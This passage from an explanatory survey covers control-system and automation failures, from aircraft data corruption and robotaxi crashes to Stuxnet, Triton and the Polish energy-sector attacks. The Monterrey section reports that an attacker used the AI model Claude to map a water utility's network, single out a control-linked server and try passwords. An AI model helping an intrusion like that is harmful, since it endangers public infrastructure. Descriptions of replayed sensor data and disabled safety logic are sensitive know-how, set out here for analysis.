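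This was the only such accident in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Certification rules allow an effect of this severity, classed as "hazardous", about once in 10 million flight hours, so the design met its safety target even though the accident injured a third of the people on board. The rate would also have been hard to predict. Investigators know of three spells of spikes in 128 million hours of operation, but two came from the same unit, two years apart, which suggests a weakness in a few units rather than a small, equal risk in all. ATSB (2011) records in a separate notice that Airbus redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it.

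### Data corrupted inside the machine

A particle strike, which investigators could not confirm as a cause in 2008, was proposed again as an explanation for an incident in 2025. On 30 October that year, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). The bureau thinks the drop probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

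Early news reports described a sharp loss of altitude. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, gives the loss as about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants still had minor injuries, because a quick change of pitch can throw people about without moving the aircraft very far.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If a computer stores an angle of 2 degrees as binary 00000010 and a particle flips the bit worth 64, the stored angle becomes 66 degrees. The sensor measured correctly and the code is unchanged, but every later calculation that uses the stored angle uses the wrong value.

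Airbus asked for immediate changes to around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The European regulator, EASA, made the change compulsory the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify every ELAC that had the newer software standard, L104, before the aircraft's next flight with passengers. Industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) said this meant returning to the previous version for about two-thirds of the affected jets. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, but only about 550 were likely to need work. The FAA estimated three hours' labour for each, costing $255.

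The cause is less certain than the remedy. The NTSB issued a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The record on NTSB Reports lists the design of the ELAC software, a concern raised by Airbus, as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as still open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, uses similar wording and gives the worst case as an elevator movement severe enough to exceed the airframe's structural limits. Neither the NTSB record nor the directive mentions radiation, so that part of the explanation rests on Airbus's statement.

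Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suggests how a software update could make an aircraft more sensitive to particles. He explains that aircraft mostly rely on several channels doing the same calculation, so that the others outvote a channel with a flipped bit. Software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team stored three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, and restored any copy that had changed. He suspects that the new ELAC software added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this sort, though he says this is a guess.

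Airlines could return to the earlier software version within hours, so regulators did not need to wait for a full explanation. But reverting would also have removed an ordinary programming error in the new version, so an absence of further incidents would not show that radiation was to blame.

### True readings in the wrong category

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour with an operator behind the wheel. Its sensors worked. The NTSB's November 2019 report found that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected her shortly afterwards.

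The program first labelled the pedestrian a vehicle, then "other", then switched back and forth before choosing a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old label, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The program did not predict that the car would hit her until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

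It then waited another second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause needless hard braking. At 44 miles an hour, the car covered roughly 20 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop, a distance it travelled in 1.4 seconds. It had ample room to stop when the system first detected her. With 1.2 seconds left, it was slightly too late to stop, but immediate full braking could have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to below 20.

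A misclassification also led a Cruise robotaxi to drag a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver had struck the woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the perception software misclassified the situation, and the planning software pulled over instead of staying still. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the accident, found that the system had registered a collision from the side. The robotaxi moved to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet, although one of its cameras had her legs in view.

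Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible rule because it takes the car out of traffic. Cruise treated this as a safe state, but it was safe only if nobody was under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November and estimated that a similar collision could cause a serious injury once in 10 million to 100 million miles, a range so wide that it gives little guidance about when the next one would have occurred.

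Later recalls have followed the same pattern with milder results. On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi from the Amazon subsidiary Zoox hit a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had detected the car approaching from the side and predicted that it would keep moving, but the car stopped. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. Earlier, in December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle to the lane. A Waymo robotaxi misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same program, so the second was almost bound to repeat the first one's mistake.

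Bulusu calls mismatches between the physical situation and a computer's interpretation of it "control-semantic" faults, and thinks they account for a large portion of failures in practice. They can occur even when every signal is labelled correctly. A drone that picks up a heavier load responds differently to its motors, and if its software keeps the old settings, it can become unstable even though every sensor reads correctly. Testing often misses such faults because laboratory conditions match the designers' assumptions.

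### What comparing sensors can catch

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Two are enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft with it switched off. A fail-operational system must keep working with a correct reading, so it needs at least three. It can then use the middle value, which a single faulty sensor can never push outside the range of the two good ones. If three sensors read 2, 3 and 50 degrees, the middle value is 3, while the average is about 18.

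A system that compares three sensors and rejects the outlier can fail when two of them go wrong in the same way. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same position. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained full control by switching off some of the air data units. Three sensors of the same design are prone to common-cause failure when exposed to the same icy air. Someone deliberately falsifying readings would also try to make them agree.

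A plausibility check can sometimes expose a fault that the sensors share, because it uses a different kind of measurement. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of climb, and other instruments supply both. An aircraft with its nose up 10 degrees and climbing at 4 degrees has an angle of attack of about 6 degrees. This kind of check would have rejected the 74.5-degree reading in Ethiopia, and so would a simple upper limit, since no airliner normally flies near that angle.

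Limits can also discard true readings. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's computers treated any angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, which seemed reasonable for an aircraft in the air. When the measured speed fell below that limit, the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still falling. When a pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again, so the correct action appeared to make things worse.

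Comparing sensors or adding a third would not have saved Elaine Herzberg, because radar and lidar both detected something. The program needed to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake for anything solid in its path, even an object it could not classify. The modified Volvo's original emergency braking might have done this, but Uber disabled it whenever its own computer was driving. A car that brakes for unclassified objects will sometimes stop hard for steam or a plastic bag, and a driver behind may run into it. Uber added the one-second delay to try to avoid these needless stops.

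### The officer who doubted the alarm

A person can recognise a situation that the designers left out. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow early on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

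He gave his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service, and ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he had not been sure and put the odds at about even.

His doubt was better founded than those odds suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack occurs on one night in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an alarm on its own would mean only about a 1% chance of an attack. A computer could also do this calculation, and could apply a rule that a first strike is unlikely to involve only five missiles, but somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand.

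The Petrov case is weak evidence for human review in general, because it is a single decision that became famous for being right. The same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack with five missiles, and people would judge him very differently. His report was also only one step in the Soviet chain of command, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to a launch.

Accident reports have the opposite bias, because they mostly leave out the alarms that people correctly overrule. In Tempe the operator was watching a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, alongside Uber's poor supervision. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he also had radar that did not depend on the satellites. The Ohio operators in the 2003 blackout had outside information too, but they trusted their screens, which showed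 no alarms. The crews of the two 737s had to diagnose a system they barely knew while it pushed their planes towards the ground.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their maintenance log entry listed the airspeed and altitude warnings but left out the shaking control column and the switches they had used to cut the power. Mechanics dealt with the problems it listed, and the next morning another crew took off with the faulty sensor still in place.

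## Forensic reports: tampering with controllers

Investigators of tampering can't assume that nobody has edited a plant's logs, as the investigators of the Lion Air crash could with the flight recorder. In several of the best-documented cases, people at first noticed only a side effect, such as a computer that kept restarting or a plant that stopped for no obvious reason.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main plant for enriching uranium. These centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. A Belarusian antivirus company found the software in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting.

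Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, spent three years analysing Stuxnet and describes two versions of it in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The older version attacked the system that protected Iran's centrifuges. The centrifuges broke often, so engineers had added valves that cut a failing machine off from the others and released excess gas pressure. This version of Stuxnet kept valves shut so that the pressure rose. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop until the attack ended.

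The newer version sped the centrifuges up by about a third for 15 minutes. About a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a standstill and bringing them back up. The control room's screens kept showing the normal speed.

A replayed recording is harder to detect than the steady 230 on the village tank's display, because it contains the small fluctuations of a real sensor. Besides misleading the operators, it can prevent an automatic shutdown that relies on the same readings.

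International inspectors' records show that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Stuxnet probably caused many of these removals, though the machines also broke for ordinary reasons. Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed far more centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually so that the failures would look like poor engineering. The journalist David Sanger, citing unnamed officials, reported in 2012 that managers at Natanz dismissed staff over the failures.

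### Triton

In 2017 intruders altered the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security company FireEye disclosed the case that December and named the intruders' software Triton. Fortune's *Hackers Successfully Shut Down Some ‘Critical Infrastructure’* (2017) reported that the hackers were probably working for a government.

Disabling a protective system does no damage by itself, and operators see nothing unusual. The harm comes later, when the process passes a limit and nothing stops it. In a well-run plant that might take years, but an intruder who can also command the ordinary controllers could cause it the same day. FireEye found that these intruders had also reached the ordinary controls.

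Each of the plant's protective controllers contained three processors that ran the same program and checked one another. On 4 August 2017 the altered code failed this check. The controllers treated the mismatch as an internal fault and went to their safe state, which shut down the plant and led to the discovery of the tampering. The intruders almost certainly did not intend the shutdown, because they had easier ways to stop the plant. According to a US Department of Justice indictment unsealed in 2022, they meant the protective system to look normal while the plant ran unsafely.

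Unlike the shared error on Ariane 5, the change had apparently not affected each processor in the same way, so the comparison detected it. A more careful intruder might have passed the check, so the safe outcome was partly luck. It also took two shutdowns to expose the intrusion. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, later said that Triton had already stopped the plant in June, and that people had blamed a mechanical fault.

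Each controller also had a simpler barrier, a key switch that could block changes to its program. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that someone had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a similar lapse.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants in Poland. CERT Polska (2026), the national team that responds to such incidents, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

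CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes what the intruders did after getting into the unmanned substations that connect more than 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. Each substation has a remote terminal unit, through which the local grid company monitors and controls the site. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some of these units, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. In two cases they also disabled relays that detect and isolate electrical faults. Many of the devices still had their factory passwords.

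The grid companies lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The turbines and solar panels kept generating because they did not need the remote link. CERT Polska warns that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but it cites analyses showing that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped at once. The small size of each site therefore limited the possible damage, whatever the intruders knew or intended.

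The larger heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders had explored its network for months, with a particular interest in industrial systems, before trying to erase the data on its computers. Security software blocked the attempt.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes another target, a smaller heat plant that serves about 50,000 residents. At around seven in the morning, the plant's steam turbine and process-water treatment system both stopped. According to the plant's staff, the intruders had switched the controllers to stop mode and set a password that prevented anyone from restarting them. The operators restored the factory settings and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

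Contractors were doing maintenance at the site, so the plant assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and treated the event as a possible intrusion.

By then much of the evidence had gone. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but deleted their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that the logs were unrecoverable. The intruders had wrecked the device through which they entered the plant, and had reset the equipment they used at a wind farm. Over more than three months, the investigators traced the intruders back from the heat plant, through a private mobile network that a grid company used for remote control, to the wind farm. One router there still had a record of logins even after the intruders reset it.

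Records from the mobile operator and the plant's network agree on the times, so the evidence for this route is fairly good. The evidence for what happened inside the controllers is weaker and depends largely on what the staff remembered.

The intruders stayed in the plant's network until about ten past ten, almost three hours after recovery work began, and could perhaps have stopped the controllers again. Recovering from tampering can be harder than repairing an ordinary breakdown because the intruders may interfere with the work.

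### Altered programs in the United States

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from seven US agencies, describes tampering that is much harder to notice than stopping a controller. The agencies say that since at least March 2026 a group affiliated with Iran has reached controllers connected directly to the internet in water systems, energy systems and local government. The intruders copied the controllers' programs, altered some of them and falsified data on operators' displays.

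According to an update of 22 July 2026, the intruders loaded a program at one victim that kept the normal operating instructions but added others that overrode the safe limits. More generally, the agencies report that changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to operators.

Suppose an intruder did this to the village tank. The altered program would still open the valve at 150 centimetres and, on most nights, close it at 240. It would ignore the shut-off level only under some further condition, such as very low water use in the village. An operator could watch the tank for weeks without seeing anything wrong. The altered instructions would lie dormant like the one-byte bug, so ordinary testing could miss them too. If the owner had kept a trusted copy of the program, comparing the two would reveal the changes at once.

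The advisory is good evidence of how the tampering worked, because analysts examined the altered program, but it gives much less detail about the harm. It reports operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but does not identify the plant whose limits were overridden or describe how close it came to an accident. If the plant has a separate protective system, disabling an alarm in the controller may not disable it.

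On 19 August, the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, announced another joint warning, this time about controllers made by Siemens. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026) says that attackers are using AI to write scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. The threatened models include safety controllers, the kind of device that Triton altered.

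The agencies describe the activity they have seen as reconnaissance and the development of attack methods, and they judge that the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt plants later. Their advisory names no attacker or victim and lists only damage that could follow. The agencies do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They say that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed for such work, but they give no measurements. The warning is a sound reason to take a controller off the internet, but it is weak evidence about how much AI has changed the danger, because a competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI.

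### Access and engineering knowledge

Tampering rarely destroys equipment, although many controllers are easy to find. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* cites data from Cato Networks, a security company, showing that more than 14,000 internet addresses in 70 countries received requests to read controller data between September and November 2025. All attempts to change anything came from a single machine. The article concludes that many attackers would like to wreck a plant, but few have the engineering knowledge to do it.

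The article draws on *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's own summary is more cautious than the article. It calls many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy", which could mean that the attackers lacked knowledge or that they made little effort.

The best evidence for the claim is an attack on an Israeli food producer in May 2026. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that engineers investigating rising temperatures in the cold rooms expected a mechanical failure. They found that someone had changed the controllers' settings and safety limits, forced valves to stay open and locked the operators out. Liquid refrigerant had reached the compressors and destroyed them, because a compressor can squeeze a gas but not a liquid. Whoever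 planned the attack evidently knew this. Rebuilding the system took most of a week.

Help Net Security contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. It was meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but the function that should have done this only added text to a settings file. The part that copied the software from one computer to another worked. This difference fits the claim, since copying the software required no knowledge of water treatment.

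But ZionSiphon would have failed anyway, because an error in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target made it delete itself. A water engineer would not have prevented this ordinary programming bug. The researchers may also have found an unfinished version. Two cases from one quarter aren't enough to show that knowledge made the difference, particularly when one of the failures has another explanation.

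Several other cases count against the strong form of the claim. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) describes a student in Taiwan who sent a false emergency signal by radio on 5 April and stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. He needed to understand the radio system, whose security settings had reportedly not changed in 19 years. He did not need to know how a train works, because the designers had rightly made it easy to stop a train in an emergency.

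The student caused a delay, but attackers with modest knowledge have also done physical damage. Kaspersky cites an intrusion at Køge in Denmark that burst a water main, and a Polish schoolboy who derailed trams. The boy, a 14-year-old in Łódź, switched the points with a converted television remote control in 2008, and the derailments injured about a dozen people. He had studied the tram lines and noted which junctions suited his purpose, so he needed some knowledge of the process, but he could get it by watching trams.

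Attacks also fail for reasons other than the attackers' lack of knowledge. A Swedish minister said that built-in protection had stopped an attempted attack on a thermal power plant in 2025. In Poland that same year, according to Kaspersky, intruders at water facilities in five towns were in some cases able to alter how equipment ran. They may not have known how to cause damage, or they may not have wanted to, since a government that gains access to another country's water supply may prefer to save that access for a war.

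The claim therefore seems right about lasting damage to complicated machinery, but mostly wrong about outages and simple processes. Stuxnet's makers had to know how a particular centrifuge breaks, while the intruders at the Polish heat plant only had to put the controllers into stop mode. They managed this even though they had prepared too poorly to connect to some of the plant's motor drives.

Attackers with access can also gain some of the knowledge they lack. A controller's program records which valve opens when and which limits the designers considered dangerous. The group in the US advisory copied these programs before altering them. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that some groups have moved from broad scanning to studying how commands travel through a plant and affect its equipment. An owner who relies on attackers' ignorance may therefore lose that protection once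 they have spent a few weeks inside the network.

AI could give attackers the knowledge they need faster. The best evidence so far comes from an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files recovered from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos reports that an unknown attacker used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to explore the utility's office network in January 2026. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but Claude picked out a server that linked the office network to the control systems, identified it as an important target and found its login page. Claude then produced lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

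Dragos concludes that AI made the control systems easier to find and shortened the work from days or weeks to hours, but added no new ability to attack industrial equipment. Help Net Security goes too far in saying that the model supplied exactly what attackers had lacked. Recognising an industrial server is useful to an attacker, but it takes knowledge of computer networks, not of which valve will ruin a compressor. The attempt ended before anyone could see whether the model had that knowledge too.

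Kaspersky expects AI to close the gap between today's attackers and the makers of Stuxnet fairly soon. The Monterrey case gives this forecast only a little support. It doesn't show the limit of what AI could do for attackers either, since the models date from the winter of 2025–26 and the defence needed only a stronger password. An AI model could plausibly read a stolen controller program and explain which limits matter, saving an attacker a good deal of study. None of these investigations documents an attack in which AI did this and equipment broke as a result.

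### What investigators do not see

The known cases are a poor guide to how often tampering happens. In the second quarter of 2026, researchers described fast16, malicious software from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations, including simulated explosions. It did not alter controllers, but it gave engineers slightly wrong numbers with no sign of an error, and Kaspersky thinks someone used it in practice. If fast16 stayed hidden for two decades, other tampering may be hidden too, though nobody knows how much.

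People also mistake tampering for accidents, as the Polish heat plant did when it blamed its contractors, and accidents for tampering. In 2021 the local sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to raise the amount of lye in the drinking water of Oldsmar, Florida, more than a hundredfold. An operator noticed and reversed the change. The FBI later said it could not confirm an intrusion, and the former city manager said the operator had probably changed the setting by accident. By then, people had cited the case in articles and speeches for two years as proof of the danger to water supplies.

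Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct. The Israeli food producer is unnamed, the US advisories do not identify the victims, and FireEye did not name the Saudi plant. Companies understandably want to stay anonymous, since publicity can attract further attackers and lawsuits. But anonymity prevents outside engineers from checking whether a separate protective system was working, or whether the damage had another cause.

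Investigators often disagree about who was responsible. A security company at first suggested that Iran was behind Triton, but a later US indictment charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. The Slovak security company ESET linked the December attacks in Poland to Sandworm, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, while Polish investigators found links to a different Russian group. In 2026 US officials suspected Iran of changing the displayed fuel tank levels at American petrol stations, but according to Kaspersky, the intruders left so little evidence that the government may never be sure who they were.

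A designer often doesn't need to know who the attacker was, because the same interlock works against anyone. The attacker's identity matters more for judging what they were capable of and why the attack stopped short. A skilled government group that held back and amateurs who failed can leave the same evidence, an altered setting and no damage, but the forecast would be very different in each case.

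Many of the investigators also sell protection against attacks. Dragos concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone will become less effective and that plants need monitoring, which it sells. In the same article, Dragos plays down the fear that AI can already attack industrial equipment by itself, so the article is not simply an advertisement. An account is more credible when someone with a different interest confirms it. In Poland, two manufacturers of the damaged devices independently confirmed CERT Polska's account, even though it drew attention to weaknesses in their products. Much of the argument about engineering knowledge depends on the account of the Israeli food plant, which comes from Profero, the security company that handled the response.

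## Collections of incidents and the explanations drawn from them

Investigating one accident can explain it in detail, but finding out whether its cause is common requires comparing many failures. *Out of control* (2003), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the main cause entered the system. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers, attributes 15 of the incidents (44%) primarily to inadequate specification, seven to changes made after the system entered service, five to design and programming, five to operation and maintenance, and two to installation.

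These shares are rough. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share due to specification would run from about 29% to 61%. The sample was probably far from random, because HSE wanted case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented. HSE also kept the analysis from the 1995 edition unchanged, saying that the lessons still applied.

Sorting the incidents also takes judgement. Competent analysts could attribute the village tank flood to design, specification or a change after commissioning. The one-byte bug was a design error, but it caused the flood only after the operator raised the shut-off level, and a specification that stated the tank's full depth might also have prevented it.

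### Errors in two spacecraft

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each error from the fault in the program back to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake likely.

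About half of the safety-related faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. Others were missing operations, often checks that an input was reasonable, or mistakes in how the software exchanged information with other components. Wrong values for a limit or condition were especially risky, since 73% of these faults were safety-related.

Most of these faults began with someone misunderstanding the requirements, and in nearly half of those safety-related cases a requirement was missing. Mistakes in exchanges between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, such as software developers and systems engineers, rather than within them. Errors that did not affect safety were more likely to begin later, in the design phase. This contrast is stronger evidence than HSE's shares, because both kinds of error came from the same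 projects and the same person classified them.

The engineers caught all of these errors before they could do harm, so the errors that testing missed might look different. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, partly addressed this doubt by studying 463 problem reports from testing and nearly 200 from spacecraft in operation. They found that engineers were still discovering requirements after launch, in much the same ways as during testing. NASA (2013) describes another internal review, which traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or interface had to do.

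Programming faults are more prominent in other NASA records. In some projects, coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. Those records cover every fault that led to a software change, including harmless ones, so they don't necessarily conflict with Lutz's finding about safety.

### Failures in service

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a more recent collection by Prokop, classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 90% of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and stopped or lagged badly in the other 15%. A spring that shuts a valve when the controller stops sending signals would therefore have no effect in most cases like these. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in four of the 55.

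Prokop judged that 40% of the incidents came from missing code, because the designers had not anticipated the situation. She attributed only 18% to traditional programming errors. She counts the Ariane 5 incident as a programming error rather than missing code. HSE's analysts might well have blamed the specification, which left out the rocket's flight path.

She also judged that 16% of the incidents arose from something the project could not reasonably have known, a category she calls highly subjective. It includes the 737 MAX crashes, which is hard to accept because a test in Boeing's simulator had pointed to the danger six years before the first crash. Removing the MAX would only reduce the category from nine of the 55 incidents to eight, but the example shows how much the classification depends on what the classifier knows about a project's history.

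Researchers who classify incidents also depend on what the original investigators looked into. Leveson, an engineer at MIT who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software but never examined how the engineers had developed it. A researcher working from such reports can record that the software was faulty but can't determine why.

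The categories fit modern vehicles less well. Software that learns to recognise pedestrians from examples has no written rule for doing so, so an analyst can't easily tell a missing requirement from a badly learned one. In 2018 Banerjee and colleagues analysed 5,328 occasions when a self-driving test car in California handed control back to its driver or the driver took over. Twelve companies had reported these from about 1.1 million miles of driving. The researchers attributed 64% to the machine-learning software that recognises objects and plans the car's movements. They relied on short notes from the companies, and the data end in 2016, so the share may not hold for current robotaxis.

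Waterfall, which sells security equipment for industrial plants, counted 76 publicly reported attacks that disrupted physical operations in 2024, affecting about 1,000 sites. Most involved ransomware, which locks a company's data until it pays, and often the company stopped production because its office computers were unusable. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often intruders alter controllers as they did in Saudi Arabia or Poland, and it omits any tampering that victims mistook for a breakdown or kept quiet.

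Wrong or missing requirements recur across the British and NASA studies, which used different samples and categories. That agreement has some value as evidence, but hindsight would also produce it, because after almost any accident somebody can write the sentence that the specification should have contained. This objection applies less to Lutz's comparison, because the harmless errors were examined with the same hindsight.

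### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, writing better requirements can never be enough to prevent accidents. These systems have complex interactions and are tightly coupled. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if events follow one another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

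His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel lamp indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The trained operators could have managed each failure alone, but the combination misled them for more than two hours.

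The village tank is at the other extreme. It has few parts, and if the water rises 2 centimetres a minute, it takes half an hour to get from the shut-off level of 240 centimetres to the rim, which gives someone time to act.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help much, because each one adds interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. He also thought tightly coupled systems with complex interactions need to be managed in contradictory ways. Tight coupling requires strict central rules, because there is no time to debate, while complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise.

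Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, replied that some organisations manage both, and called them high-reliability organisations. From the mid-1980s they studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company that ran a nuclear plant. On a carrier, senior officers make most decisions, but during flight operations whoever is closest to a problem has authority over it, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, have several people watch the same events, and report their own mistakes without expecting punishment.

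The researchers who studied high-reliability organisations had chosen ones with good safety records, the opposite bias to that of a collection of accidents. Organisations with the same habits but worse luck would not have been in the sample. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested their theory and Charles Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls behind an apparently excellent record and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Aircraft carrier crews also have the advantage of practising their dangerous task many times a day, whereas the staff of an automated plant may meet a particular emergency once in a career.

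Evidence can't easily settle the dispute, because Perrow's followers can say that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and his opponents can say that an organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable. Both sides could cite the FAA's router failure as support. The failure spread from one remote site to most of the country's control centres, as Perrow would expect, but controllers still landed the aircraft already in the air.

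In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply Perrow's idea to power grids and other infrastructure run partly by AI. They argue that a small fault in an AI system could spread through connected networks, particularly from electricity and communications networks, and that people should keep authority over decisions with serious consequences. They would still leave millisecond tasks, such as balancing a grid, to machines. Their argument about coupling is plausible, but they give no cases of an AI fault spreading this way.

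### Leveson's explanation

Leveson thinks Perrow gave up too early and that designers can prevent most of these accidents. She faults traditional analysis for treating an accident as a chain of failures, which leads engineers to focus on making each part more reliable. She treats safety as a matter of control instead. The system has to stay within certain limits, such as "the water stays below the rim", and an accident happens when the people and machines in charge do not enforce them. This can happen even when every part works as specified.

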